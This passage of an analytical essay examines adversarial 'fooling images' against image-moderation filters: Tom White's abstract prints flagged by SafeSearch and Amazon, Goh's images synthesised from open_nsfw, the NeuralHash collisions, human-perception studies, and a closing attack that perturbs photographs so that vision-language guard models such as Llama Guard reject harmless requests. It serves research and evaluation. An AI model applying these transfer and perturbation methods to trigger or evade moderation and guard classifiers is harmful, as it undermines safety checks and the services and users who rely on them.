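| Inception-V3 | 92.7% | 27.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 90.9% | 13.9% |
| VGG-11 | 80.1% | 6.7% |

Both sets scored perfectly on the source network, so success there does not predict success on other networks. The DeepDream figures are in the same range as the 17% to 21% for evolved images transferred between AlexNet and GoogLeNet. The comparison covers only convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and it counts labels regardless of confidence.

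Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-In Inversion*, tried something closer to White's simulated lighting. At every step they multiplied each colour channel by a random factor between about 0.4 and 2.7 and shifted it by a random amount, so the search couldn't rely on exact colours. They also moved the image around at random and built it up from a small patch in the centre. When they made the images on a vision transformer, a range of other networks recognised 77.0% of them on average, against 35.2% for DeepDream. When they used ResMLP, a network without convolutions or attention, the advantage disappeared (49.2% against 51.3%). Most of the networks still recognised more of the Plug-In Inversion images, but a few recognised far more of the DeepDream ones. Since the method changes several things at once, the effect of the colour changes alone is unknown.

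Resemblance to the class may matter more than bold shapes, which can't fully explain why some images transfer. The evolved patterns of Nguyen and colleagues also had clean edges and smooth areas, but only about a fifth of them fooled a model with a different architecture. DeepInversion's pictures are recognisable, with clouds around a balloon and forest below a volcano. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) similarly observes that when photographs are altered, the methods with very high transfer typically add strong visual features of the target class.

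Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) reached the same conclusion by a different method in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Starting from noise, they synthesised images that produce the same activations as a given photograph in a chosen layer of a network. Images matched at late layers often looked like noise. How well other networks recognised the synthesised images was a good predictor of how well people did. The researchers conclude that each network ignores some differences between images that other networks and people do not.

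If the images that transfer best are the ones that show the class, transferable false alarms are much harder to make. The most transferable image for a nudity filter would then be a picture of a naked person, and flagging it would be correct. To fool several filters, an image has to contain the features they share without depicting the content those features indicate.

### Recent work on altered photographs

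Most transfer studies from 2025 and 2026 start from photographs, so they bear on fooling images only indirectly. Awad and colleagues used eight source networks and sixteen larger targets, and changed 2,000 photographs by up to 16 levels out of 255. Half of the networks had ordinary training and half had adversarial training, which means training on deliberately altered pictures. Ordinary targets classified 32.88% of the photographs correctly when the alterations came from ordinary networks, and 26.58% when they came from adversarially trained ones. Adversarially trained targets kept 48.09% against ordinary sources but only 13.16% against sources trained like themselves. (Such networks usually make more mistakes on untouched photographs too, so part of that last drop may have nothing to do with the attack.)

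*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also reports strong transfer among adversarially trained classifiers, even between different architectures, and weak transfer everywhere else. Among the adversarially trained classifiers, a simple attack did about as well as one designed for transfer. The two studies differ on whether ordinary targets are much affected, and the six-point gap that Awad and colleagues found is modest, but someone making fooling images for an unknown model might do well to search on an adversarially trained one. The result for the shifted copy of CLIP is consistent with this.

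Awad and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success. Making a model output one chosen label is much harder. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports average success rates between 0.6% and 7.7% for targeted attacks on three transformers, and the higher figure comes from its own improved method. It is unclear which kind of result applies to moderation. A filter with two outputs can only mislabel a safe picture as "explicit", so any mistake is the one the attacker wants. But many mistakes on ImageNet are between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, and a filter has no similar classes that are easy to confuse.

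Deepfake detectors resemble moderation classifiers more than ImageNet networks do, because they also usually make a two-way decision and often start from a public network. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depends heavily on what the source and target have in common. Shared architecture mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. A failed transfer from a single source is therefore weak evidence that the target is robust, since the two models may have too little in common. Moderation filters can also be built on public networks, such as ImageNet networks and CLIP. A closed service built on one of these would probably be easier to fool than one trained from scratch, but providers rarely say what they started from.

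Vision-language models seem harder to fool with images made for another model. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes small changes to photographs that disrupt the link between a model's confidence and whether its answer is right. On a scale where 1 is a perfect link and 0.5 is none, the changes lowered the attacked model's score by 0.44 to 0.76. The same images lowered three other models' scores by 0.02 or less on average, and never by more than about 0.05. This is limited evidence about guard models, because the images were made using only two models and the attack did not aim at a particular answer.

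Attacks that change a photograph in broader ways seem to transfer better between models. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) searches for natural-looking transformations using only a model's outputs. Its images transferred to convolutional networks, transformers and adversarially trained models much more reliably than those of comparable query-based methods. This fits the idea that fine pixel noise is what fails to transfer.

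### What a controlled test would need

None of these experiments isolates the effect of printable shapes. White's prints differ from the evolved images in the marks, the simulated printing, the number of source networks and the selection of examples. A better experiment would use the same classes and pool of source networks throughout, and test all eight combinations of pixels or strokes, with or without simulated printing and lighting, and one source network or six. Every search should stop at the same score on its source networks, because an image pushed to 99.99% may transfer better to other models than one that stopped at 90%.

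The test networks should not share an architecture or any training photographs with the source networks. The researchers would have to report every image they made and count how many pass a score threshold such as 0.9, instead of how many keep their top label. People would also need to look at the images and set aside any that show the class.

To measure transfer between moderation classifiers, an experiment could make images using only open_nsfw and LAION's detector, then test them on NudeNet and a few hosted services. It would also need random drawings in the same colors, made without any search, as a control. Otherwise, a filter that flags any arrangement of pink and brown shapes would make transfer look much better than it is.

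## Have such images set off real moderation filters?

A few such images have set off real moderation filters, but most of the reports come from the people who made the images. The best-documented case is Tom White's *Synthetic Abstractions*, a 2018 series that includes *Pitch Dream*. In 2016 Gabriel Goh, then a PhD student, used Yahoo's open_nsfw to generate pictures. By Goh's own account, these pictures do contain explicit content, which would mean that flagging them is not a false alarm.

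### White's screen prints

White told Anika Meier, in an interview seven or eight years after the series, that White's earlier prints of cellos and electric fans hadn't surprised people much. So White used the same program to target pornography filters, aiming for extreme "misalignment", meaning harmless abstract art that common vision systems such as Google SafeSearch treat as a threat.

It is less clear what score the search was raising. White told Bailey that the only "ground truth" for a drawing was an unfiltered collection of training images, which in this case were pornographic. That sounds as if the search used classifiers White could run locally. In the later interview, White mentions using "filters that worked well with SafeSearch", which could mean substitute classifiers chosen because their scores agreed with Google's.

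The difference affects how surprising the results are. If White queried Google and Amazon at every step, their flags show only that the search worked. If White searched on an open model and the finished designs then triggered two commercial services, the designs transferred between models. White probably combined the two approaches, searching on open models and keeping the designs that also worked on the services. In each case, White tuned the prints to the services that later flagged them, so their success rate is little evidence of how well images made for another filter would work.

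Published results exist for three works. The latest comes from Le Random's *Crimson Dream*, a page in the catalogue of a digital art collection.

| Work | System | Reported result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mustard Dream* | Amazon | "Explicit nudity", 92.4% | Bailey |
| *Mustard Dream* | Tumblr | Flagged as adult content | Bailey |
| *Pitch Dream* | Google SafeSearch | "Adult" and "racy", with high confidence | White, quoted by Bailey |
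| *Pitch Dream* | Amazon | "Explicit nudity" | White, quoted by Bailey |
| *Pitch Dream* | Yahoo open_nsfw | "NSFW" | The gallery selling *Pitch Dream* |
| *Crimson Dream* | Google SafeSearch, 2023 | "Adult" likely, "racy" very likely | Le Random |

All three works succeeded, but three is a tiny sample. If White had picked them at random from a large pool of designs, a true success rate of only 37% would still produce three successes out of three about one time in twenty. They were not picked at random, because an artist shows the pieces that work. White says that all the prints in the series triggered the filters, but that covers only the designs that were printed, and nobody has published how many White dropped before then.

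Printing costs some of the effect. White starts from a digital master planned in three or four layers of ink, and the colours shift once the ink is mixed by hand. The prints often get a weaker response than the master, so White tests each one. To see how much this could matter, suppose Amazon's percentage behaves like the two-class score from earlier. Then 92.4% corresponds to a gap of about 2.5 between the logits. If printing reduced the gap by only 0.5, the score would fall to 88%. Amazon would still report the label, since its default cut-off is 50, but a platform that acts only above 90 would let the picture through. (Bailey doesn't say whether the 92.4% came from the master or from a photograph of the print.)

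### What Tumblr's flag is worth

Most of these results come from tests in which somebody sent a picture to a service and read the output, but in Tumblr's case a live platform flagged an upload. The site had just announced a ban on adult content in December 2018, and Bailey's article includes a picture of *Mustard Dream* with the flag on it.

There are two reasons to discount this evidence. It could otherwise have been the best in the case, because Tumblr doesn't appear among the services White set out to trigger. Bailey reports that the new filter was flagging all kinds of harmless pictures at the time, so a flag from it carries little information. Tumblr and Yahoo also belonged to the same parent company in 2018, so the filter may have shared data or code with open_nsfw, though no public document settles whether it did.

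Mario Klingemann also tried Tumblr, with a series called "eroGANous". He evolved the output of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, for what he called "maximum NSFW-ness", and told Bailey that Tumblr's filter was "not happy" with the results. Bailey describes the pictures as dark and unsettling, and treats them as less wholesome than White's. The filter may well have been correct to flag some of them.

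### Against 20,000 museum prints

According to Bailey, White also compared the series with human art by analysing the 20,000 screen prints in the collection of the Museum of Modern Art (MoMA) in New York, and found that Google and Amazon would block *Mustard Dream* before any of them. *Tobacco Rose*, a 1965 pop-art pin-up by Mel Ramos, came second.

This comparison is the nearest thing to a control group in White's evidence. All 20,000 pictures are ink on paper, and none was made to score highly on a classifier. If flat colours and bold shapes were enough to trigger the filters, some of the museum's abstract prints should have scored as high as White's, but none did. *Tobacco Rose*'s second place makes sense because it has the kind of content the filters are supposed to find, yet White's abstract print still outscored it. White's tick print had also outscored real photographs of ticks.

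*Mustard Dream* probably beat a fair number of pictures that nudity filters are prone to flag. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three nudity classifiers on artistic nudes, all of which it counted as safe. The classifiers flagged between 7.4% and 35.8% of the nudes from WikiArt, an online collection, and between 21.5% and 47.9% of a set of contemporary works that had been censored. If MoMA's prints included 1,000 nudes (a guess), the WikiArt rates would give between 74 and 358 flags.

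The comparison gives only a rank, though, which is hard to interpret. Google rates images with words, so its ratings alone could put one print first among 20,000 only if no other print got the same top rating. Amazon's percentages may have decided the order. White gives no scores for the museum's prints and doesn't say how many the services flagged. Ranking an abstract print first would be a striking failure if they flagged only five prints, but it would matter less if they flagged 3,000, since it would then be one of many mistakes.

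A rank also doesn't show how far ahead the print was. Unlike the museum, White searched for high scores, so the print was very likely to rank ahead. A fairer comparison would have included drawings made with the same inks and number of strokes but without the search.

### Five years later

Services replace their models without notice, so an image flagged in 2018 may not be flagged today. White released *Crimson Dream* as a digital work in March 2023. According to an artist's note in Le Random's entry for the work, Google's Vision service, the commercial interface to SafeSearch, still rated the image as likely "adult" and very likely "racy" in tests five years after White made it.

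Platforms may treat a picture with those grades differently. A platform that blocks only what is very likely "adult" would let *Crimson Dream* through. One that sends everything of the middle grade or higher to a moderator, as in Google's example, would presumably clear it after review. One that also blocks "racy" pictures would remove it without human review.

The retest covers only *Crimson Dream*, which has no published 2018 result for comparison, so it can't show whether the grades had fallen. The note doesn't include 2023 results for the other works in the series. The result also comes from the artist, on the page of a collection that bought the piece the following month. It could still be right, and anyone with the image and a Google account could check it.

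If the result is right, Google may have changed the model very little in five years, or it may have trained a new one that learned the same patterns from similar data. The second explanation would be more interesting, because the drawing would have transferred to a model that didn't exist when White made it. White doesn't know how often Google has updated the system, and suspects that newer algorithms run alongside older ones.

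White also says in the Meier interview that when you search Google Images for *Synthetic Abstractions*, two or three of the first three or four results are blurred. But Google's search engine is a separate product from its Vision service, and it may also take account of the words around a picture. Pages about the series tend to mention pornography. Posting one of the images on a new page with neutral text, next to an ordinary abstract print, would help to show whether the image or the text causes the blurring.

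White also says that the series still works, but less well than it did, because the algorithms have improved. The admission carries some weight because it goes against White's own interest. It is also hard to reconcile with some of the commentary. *The politics of visual indeterminacy in abstract AI art* (2023), an article in the journal *Leonardo*, describes White's images as remaining "near-perfectly legible" to image recognition systems. A grade of "likely" and a score of 92.4% from a model that Amazon has retired are good results for an abstract drawing, but they don't amount to near-perfect legibility. White can't tell what the filters respond to. Amazon's labels sometimes give a hint, but when people ask whether a print shows a man or a woman, White doesn't know.

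### Goh's pictures from open_nsfw

Yahoo released open_nsfw in September 2016, and Goh published pictures made with it the following month, according to Active Archives' *NSFW “dreams”*. Goh used the model's gradients to search an image generator's input codes, a method from *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016).

The 2016 paper describes such generators as close to, but not quite, true generative models, because their training doesn't constrain how the codes are distributed. That is probably why random codes don't produce sensible scenes. In *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw*, Goh writes that the generator's random pictures look mostly like abstract art, and that open_nsfw gives them low scores.

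Those low scores are a small control experiment, though Goh doesn't present them as one. They show that a picture doesn't trigger open_nsfw just by looking like abstract art, and that finding one that does takes a search.

When Goh searched for images with high scores, the results were "clearly pornographic", so they are not false positives. Goh had trained nothing on explicit images and describes the generator's training set as unrelated natural images, so the anatomy in the pictures most likely came from what open_nsfw had learned. This supports the worry that a search restricted to natural-looking pictures will tend to find actual pornography. The artist Jake Elwes similarly reworked a network trained with Yahoo's model so that it generated pornography, and made a 12-minute film of the output.

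### Two neurons that pull in opposite directions

Goh then searched for the lowest scores and got hills, streams and pleasant countryside. Open_nsfw doesn't score all pictures without nudity as equally safe because, like the two-output filter from earlier, it has a separate neuron for safe content. That neuron seems to have learned what to respond to from the harmless training pictures, which Goh suspects contained a lot of scenery.

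Pornography rarely has a landscape painting behind it, so for ordinary uploads this is a reasonable shortcut. But nothing prevents a picture from exciting both neurons. Suppose a photograph of a valley gives the explicit neuron −1 and the safe neuron 5. Its score is 1 / (1 + e^6), or 0.002. Now suppose that a synthetic picture has the same 5 on the safe neuron and 12 on the explicit one. Its score is 0.999. The second picture has as much of whatever the safe neuron looks for as the valley does, and the filter flags it anyway. (The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.)

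Goh tried exciting both neurons together. One of them still dominated, but the other contributed enough to give the pictures a very different flavour.

Goh then added a second network, Places-CNN, and searched for pictures that scored highly for both a chosen scene and explicit content. Places-CNN is an MIT classifier that sorts pictures into scene categories such as "marketplace" and "abbey". For each of eight scenes, Goh showed five of the resulting pictures beside five labelled safe for work. The table gives the lowest and highest open_nsfw score in each group of five.

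| Scene | Labelled safe for work | Labelled not safe for work |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | 0.007 to 0.04 | all 1 |
| Canyon | 0.0001 to 0.02 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Concert | 0.0003 to 0.006 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Coral reef | 0.003 to 0.01 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Desert | 0.06 to 0.9 | all 1 |
| Museum | 0.01 to 0.03 | all 1 |
| Tower | 0.0007 to 0.4 | all 1 |
| Volcano | 0.004 to 0.05 | 0.5 to 1 |

Of the 40 pictures made to be explicit, 38 scored 0.9 or more. A site that blocked everything above the 0.8 threshold that Yahoo's developers suggested would have stopped all but two.

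### Are Goh's scenes false positives?

Goh writes that the pictures, which range from garish to subtle, aren't exactly adversarial examples. The subtle ones look innocent at first, but Goh says the explicit elements are all there, "just hidden in plain sight", and viewers can't stop seeing them once they've spotted them.

If that is right, open_nsfw correctly found sexual content in a picture that a hurried moderator would have passed as a beach. The content may not break a rule, though. Mahadeokar and Pesavento, who announced the model for Yahoo, noted that a picture can be objectionable in one context and suitable in another, although they were probably not thinking of coral reefs with suggestive shapes. Flagging such a picture isn't what people usually mean by a false alarm, so these scores don't prove that a filter mistakes coral reefs for nudity.

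Goh's view can't fully settle the question, because Goh knew what the search was looking for and chose which pictures to show, including some favourites. A viewer told that a cloud contains a face will usually find one. Counting the false positives among the 40 would require showing them, mixed with the other 40, to people who knew nothing about the project.

The better candidates are in the other column, where three of the five desert pictures labelled safe for work scored 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In the other seven scenes, no "safe" picture reached 0.5. Goh doesn't comment on the desert scores or say how the pictures were made, but presumably they came from the scene objective without the explicit one. If so, nobody was trying to raise the explicit score, and these are ordinary mistakes on synthetic pictures. Smooth curves in sandy colours are an obvious possible cause.

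The case for calling the flags false is much stronger for White's series, because a few strokes of ink can't depict a body the way a generator can. It still isn't conclusive. In *Aesthetics of Neural Network Art*, Aaron Hertzmann of Adobe Research called *Pitch Dream* a demonstration of how inaccurate adult-content filters can be, but he also admitted that the image, though purely abstract, feels "oddly pornographic".

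### The NeuralHash collisions

A related kind of false match came to light in 2021. That August, Apple announced a plan to check photographs being uploaded to its cloud storage against a database of known child abuse images. The system, NeuralHash, reduces a picture to a 96-bit code designed to stay the same when the picture is resized or recompressed. Within weeks, programmers had found a version of the model in Apple's released software and published pairs of unrelated pictures that shared a code. The best-known pair is a photograph of a dog and a grey smear.

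The grey picture resembles a fooling image, but the mistake is different. A nudity classifier assigns pictures to a category with fuzzy edges, so people can disagree about whether a picture belongs there, as they can with Goh's beaches. A matching system identifies a picture as a copy of a particular picture on a list. A collision is always a false match, since the two pictures are clearly not copies, as with the grey smear and the dog.

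Comparing the codes also gives no score, only a match or no match. If codes were spread evenly, an unrelated picture would have a 1 in 2^96 chance of matching a given code, or roughly 1 in 10^29, so an outsider who sees a match has good reason to believe it is genuine.

The collisions never caused a false alarm in service because Apple never deployed the system. Apple replied that the circulating version was a generic one and that a second, private check on its servers would catch such pairs. It also intended to have people review an account only after about 30 matches. It dropped the plan in December 2022. The pairs show that a deliberate false match was possible against one component, but how the full system would have performed is unknown.

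### Nobody seems to have tested today's systems

Searches of the research literature found no systematic test of fooling images on guard models or current commercial moderation services. Companies may have run tests they haven't published. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) examines deployed moderation services, but it applies simple transformations to existing pictures.

The figures for White's prints are all from 2018 or 2023, and Goh's are from 2016. The models have since changed in kind, and White describes the change in three waves. The filters of 2018 had learned a fixed list of labels, later systems learned from captions on the internet, and the newest can reason about a scene before they answer. It is unclear whether a drawing that exploits a quirk of the first kind would also trigger a false alarm in the third. The only evidence is White's remark that the series still works on SafeSearch,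 though less well than before.

Even a small test would be informative. If someone made 100 images using open models, sent them to a current service and got no flags, the true success rate would probably be below 3%, assuming the images succeed or fail independently. Five flags would be harder to interpret, and the tester would need to send 100 unoptimised drawings in the same colours to know whether five was unusual. Because the services change without notice, the tester would also need to report the date and, where the provider gives one, the model version. Amazon publishes version numbers for its moderation model, but a SafeSearch result can include only the date.

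## Are these images really meaningless to people?

A flag on one of White's prints is a false positive only if the print doesn't show nudity. Researchers who make fooling images have mostly taken for granted that people can't see in them what the classifier detects. Nguyen and colleagues called their images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Gupta and colleagues also call SPOOF's scattered dots unrecognisable, but report no test with people. Psychologists have tested the assumption on everyday objects and digits, though not on nudity, and they disagree about what the results mean.

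### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told online participants about a machine that names pictures, sometimes with surprising answers, and asked them to guess what it had called each picture. People did better than chance in all eight experiments. Four experiments used 48 of the pattern images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved on AlexNet, a fifth used eight of their static images, and the other three used altered digits, photographs and 3D objects.

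Zhou and Firestone mainly report how many participants did better than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) re-analysed their data and calculated the average share of images on which a participant agreed with the network.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between the network's label and a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
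| Choose between the network's first and second choices | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Guess the network's label from a list of 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Answer "What is this?" from the same list | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Find the static image that fits a label, out of eight | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

The two measures differ most in the tasks with 48 labels. Someone picking at random would match the network on one image out of 48 on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched on two or more, plus half of those who matched on exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that this method would count 45% of participants picking at random as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 real participants matched the network on 24 or more images. The original measure shows that people's guesses and the network's labels are related, but it gives little idea of how closely.

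Most of the agreement came from a minority of the images. The "chainlink fence" image looks like a chainlink fence, and the "computer keyboard" image has rows of rectangles. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

A rough calculation suggests that people weren't recognising most of the others. Suppose a participant knows the network's label for a share k of the images and guesses blindly on the rest. With n labels to choose from, the average agreement is k + (1 − k)/n. The 74.2% from the first task gives k = 0.48, but the 10.1% from the list of 48 gives k = 0.08 for the same images. Recognition shouldn't depend so heavily on the length of the list, but elimination would. Participants can rule out "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob, but not "bagel", "pretzel" and probably several others.

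Zhou and Firestone concede much of this. They think it unlikely that participants truly recognised most of the images, and compare them to a cloud that looks like a dog but doesn't appear to be one. A classifier has no output for that difference because it has to pick the label that fits best, as the participants did.

An image can also be informative without being recognisable. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people synthetic images that strongly excite one part of a network, then asked which of two new images would also excite it (*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*). People were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and 92% of the time when shown natural images instead.

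### Choosing the wrong answers

In the first of their own experiments, Dujmović and colleagues showed people ten of the 48 images, with four possible labels for each. One group chose between the network's label and three random ones, and agreed with the network on 49.8% of the images. For the other group, the three alternatives named objects that shared some visible feature with the image. For example, the network labeled an image containing a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement in this group was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance.

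Zhou and Firestone anticipated this problem, so they had people pick between the network's first and second choices. Dujmović and colleagues object that the network usually gave its first choice over 99% confidence, so its second choice may not have seemed like a plausible alternative to people.

The competing labels are open to objection too, since the researchers picked them by eye. In a later experiment, they chose the competing labels from suggestions made by 20 people for each picture, avoiding any close in meaning to the network's label. Agreement with the network fell below chance, but people will usually prefer a label that comes to mind unprompted over one that doesn't. Dujmović and colleagues note that the networks picked their label confidently with all the competing labels available. But softmax can turn a modest lead into near certainty, and Zhou and Firestone note that applying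 it to the participants' votes could make people look very confident too.

So the wrong labels determine what the experiment measures. Most of the pattern images contain something connected with the class, which is enough for people to choose its label over random ones, but most don't identify the class clearly enough for people to choose it over competing ones. In an experiment on a nudity filter, people would probably choose "nude" over "bus" for a pink curve, which would show little more than that the curve is the colour of skin. If they still chose "nude" over "peach", "sand dune" and "vase", that would be stronger evidence that the picture suggests a body.

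The choice of images matters as much. Nguyen and colleagues evolved five images for each class, and Dujmović and colleagues asked people which looked most and least like the class. When the alternatives were random wrong labels, people agreed with the network well above chance on the most similar images and below chance on the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both. White's published prints are also a selection, so they can't show how suggestive a typical design is.

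Results for static images were mixed. Zhou and Firestone noticed that evolved static images often have a small object near the centre, which may be what people matched to the labels. When Dujmović and colleagues made static by following the gradient on AlexNet and ResNet-18, participants performed at chance, and no single image scored significantly above it. The word "meaningless" describes gradient-made static much better than evolved patterns.

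The last experiment used 20 pattern images that at least nine out of ten networks had put in the same class. Two networks picked at random agreed over 90% of the time, but people still agreed with the networks less often than chance when choosing between competing labels. The first author had removed any image that showed its class, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such images are among those that transfer, and its result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that images transfer best when they show the class.

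### Images that match a photograph inside the network

Feather and colleagues tested images, which they call model metamers, that match a photograph's activations in one layer of a network. Each layer takes its input from earlier ones, so the later layers and the label match too. If the network discarded only information that people also disregard, people would put the metamer in the same category as the photograph.

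Around 20 people in each experiment sorted metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They recognised metamers matched at early layers, which look much like the original. For metamers matched at the latest layers, their accuracy was near chance for all ten standard networks, and the researchers found no reliable pattern in their answers. Results were similar for networks trained without labels. A metamer of an explicit photograph, matched at a late layer of open_nsfw, would therefore get nearly the same score as the photograph, while people would probably see only noise.

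Adversarial training made the late metamers more recognisable in every version the researchers tried, while training on random changes of the same size didn't. These measurements support Salvatore and colleagues, who judged by eye that a few samples from robust networks were recognisable. But robustness alone doesn't explain the improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Two versions of AlexNet resisted attack equally well, but people recognised far more metamers from the one that blurs its signals before shrinking them.

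Even the best metamers from late network layers remained harder for people to recognise than photographs. Feather and colleagues say that offering 16 categories inflates the scores, because people can do better than chance even on a severely distorted picture. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports recognisable late-layer metamers made by matching several networks at once, but it measures recognisability by comparing classification outputs, so the result still needs testing with people.

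### Letting people answer "nothing"

In all of these tasks, participants had to pick one of the answers offered. *Fooling Examples* adds the missing answer in its definitions, which let a person either label an image or call it unknown, an option that a network does not have.

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) searched for images that two models label differently, such as an image that one labels a 7 and the other a 3. They did the same with the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Ninety participants rated how likely each image was to contain each class, from 0% to 100%, and were similarly free to answer zero for every class. When both models were ordinary classifiers, the images usually meant nothing to people. When one was a generative model, the image was almost always a readable digit, and people agreed with that model. This supports the argument that ordinary classifiers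 go wrong because they ignore how probable a picture is. However, the digit result only partly carried over to small photographs, and no model predicted people's answers as well as other people did.

Later studies have used more images or newer models. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) collected 200,000 answers from 400 people on 20,000 synthetic digit images. That is about ten answers per image, enough to show how opinions spread, but participants had to choose a digit from 0 to 9, so the data don't include how often they saw no digit. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik (2026) tested 17 robust classifiers on images generated by a search for ones that other models would disagree on. The classifiers agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, and participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Adversarial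 training evidently doesn't make a classifier judge images as people do, and people themselves don't always agree on images like these.

### Judging a flag

Whether people see something in a picture can depend on what they are told about it. Samaha, Boutonnet and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of meaningfulness on perception*, showed people black-and-white blotches made from pictures of familiar objects. On 15 difficult images, people named the object 11% of the time without help. A hint such as "musical instrument" raised this to 40%, and a list of 15 possible names raised it to 52%. Those pictures did contain the objects, but with an abstract print, a hint might just as easily make people report something that isn't there.

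Three kinds of flagged picture therefore need separate treatment. Viewers may find no link to nudity even after hearing why the filter flagged the picture, as they probably would with gradient-made static. They may find it suggestive only once they know the label. Or they may see a naked body unprompted, even though the artist used only a few shapes. Whether the flag is an error then depends on the platform's rules:

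| What viewers report | Rules ban only realistic nudity | Rules also ban drawn nudity | Rules also ban suggestive pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link to nudity, even with the label | Error | Error | Error |
| Something suggestive, only with the label | Error | Error | Disputable |
| A naked body, without the label | Error | Correct | Correct |

*Pitch Dream* probably belongs in the middle row. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) calls it "semi-abstract", and Hertzmann found it oddly pornographic, but both judgments were made with knowledge of what the filters had reported. Goh's subtler beaches and canyons belong in the middle or the bottom row. It is hard to decide which images belong in the middle row because a title or caption can supply the label, so a print that looks harmless on a gallery wall may look different on a page about pornography filters.

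Whether flagging an abstract nude is a false alarm depends entirely on the moderation rules. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* counts every flag on its 143 contemporary works as an error, even though social media platforms had already removed all of them.

A study should settle what people see before it asks whether the picture breaks a rule. It could do this with separate groups of viewers, since nobody can forget a suggestion on request:

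1. One group describes each picture in its own words, and "nothing" is an acceptable answer. The researchers don't mention filters or nudity.
2. Another group rates how likely the picture is to show each of several things. Nudity is on the list, along with the rivals that the first group suggested.
3. A third group learns that a filter flagged the picture as explicit, and says whether it can see why. A fourth group hears a false label, such as "landscape". If just as many people find a landscape, the hint is probably creating what they see.
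4. People who know the platform's written rules decide whether the picture breaks them.

Judges should see the pictures mixed in with real nudes, abstract nudes by artists, and unoptimised drawings in the same colours. The people who made the pictures shouldn't be judges. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three people classified 2,629 altered images that had fooled a network, along with the originals, and could report low confidence. This is a useful precedent, but all three belonged to the research group.

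The number of viewers matters too. If none of 30 people mentions nudity, the true share who would could still be nearly 10% (at 95% confidence). If none of 300 does, that upper limit falls to about 1%. The researchers would also need to decide beforehand what share makes a flag reasonable, because with enough viewers, someone will see a body in almost any image.

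## How do they compare with altered photographs and ordinary mistakes?

Most false alarms can be identified without a panel of viewers. A photograph of a woman eating lunch doesn't show nudity, so a nudity filter that flags it is wrong under any platform's rules. The flag may be an accident, or somebody may have altered the photograph slightly to cause it. Either way the picture looks normal, whereas a fooling image usually looks odd. That difference affects who is likely to upload the picture, whether anyone notices a problem, and how much damage a false alarm can do.

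### Altered photographs and guard models

Shi and colleagues imagine an attacker, perhaps a rival company, who wants a service to turn away its customers. The attacker alters harmless photographs and posts them on public sites. People download them and use them in ordinary requests, such as asking a question about the picture or asking for an edit, and the guard model rejects the requests. The attacker can't know what people will type, so the photograph has to trigger the guard model whatever text comes with it.

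The attack needs the guard's weights. It searches for pixel changes that move the guard's internal representation of the photograph towards those of varied unsafe pictures, and that make the guard more likely to answer "unsafe" when the photograph arrives with one of a few sample prompts. No pixel value may change by more than 8 levels out of 255, or 16 in a looser version.

The researchers took 100 photographs from each of two collections of everyday pictures, TextVQA and VQAv2. For each photograph, GPT-4o-mini wrote ten realistic requests that the search had not used. The table gives the success rate on those requests, with TextVQA first in each cell.

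| Guard model | Up to 8 levels | Up to 16 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78.4%, 80.5% | 82.8%, 84.3% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 77.5%, 74.0% | 79.2%, 78.7% |
| Qwen-Guard | 80.6%, 78.4% | 85.9%, 83.2% |
| ShieldVLM | 70.4%, 72.8% | 75.6%, 77.2% |

The paper's headline range of 78% to 84% matches the row for Llama Guard 3 Vision. Across all four guards, the range is 70% to 86%.

Three older attacks, adapted to the same purpose, did worse than the new method but still succeeded 59.2%, 62.2% and 68.7% of the time on Llama Guard, using TextVQA photographs altered by up to 16 levels. The best of the three is optimized only to make the answer "unsafe" likely on its sample prompts. Its success rate fell from 96.5% on those prompts to 68.7% on new text, a drop of almost 28 points, compared with 16 for the new method.

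An attacker can also choose which type of violation the classifier flags. When the unsafe pictures all came from one category, either violent crimes or sex-related crimes, Llama Guard assigned about 80% of the photographs to that category. An ordinary mistake might put a photograph in any category, including a mild one.

The researchers call the changes imperceptible, but they didn't test this with people. They used LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference on which identical pictures score 0, and got 0.21 for changes of 8 levels and 0.31 for changes of 16. The changes still worked on most images after ordinary JPEG compression, which lowered the success rate on Llama Guard from 78.4% to 71.2%, and after a blur, which lowered it to 67.0%.

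Altered photographs hardly transferred between guards. Those made for one guard triggered the others between 0.7% and 3.7% of the time, which the researchers attribute to the guards' different image encoders. This suits a rival company using the attack, because its own guard keeps working. It also means that this version of the attack doesn't work against a service that keeps its guard's weights secret.

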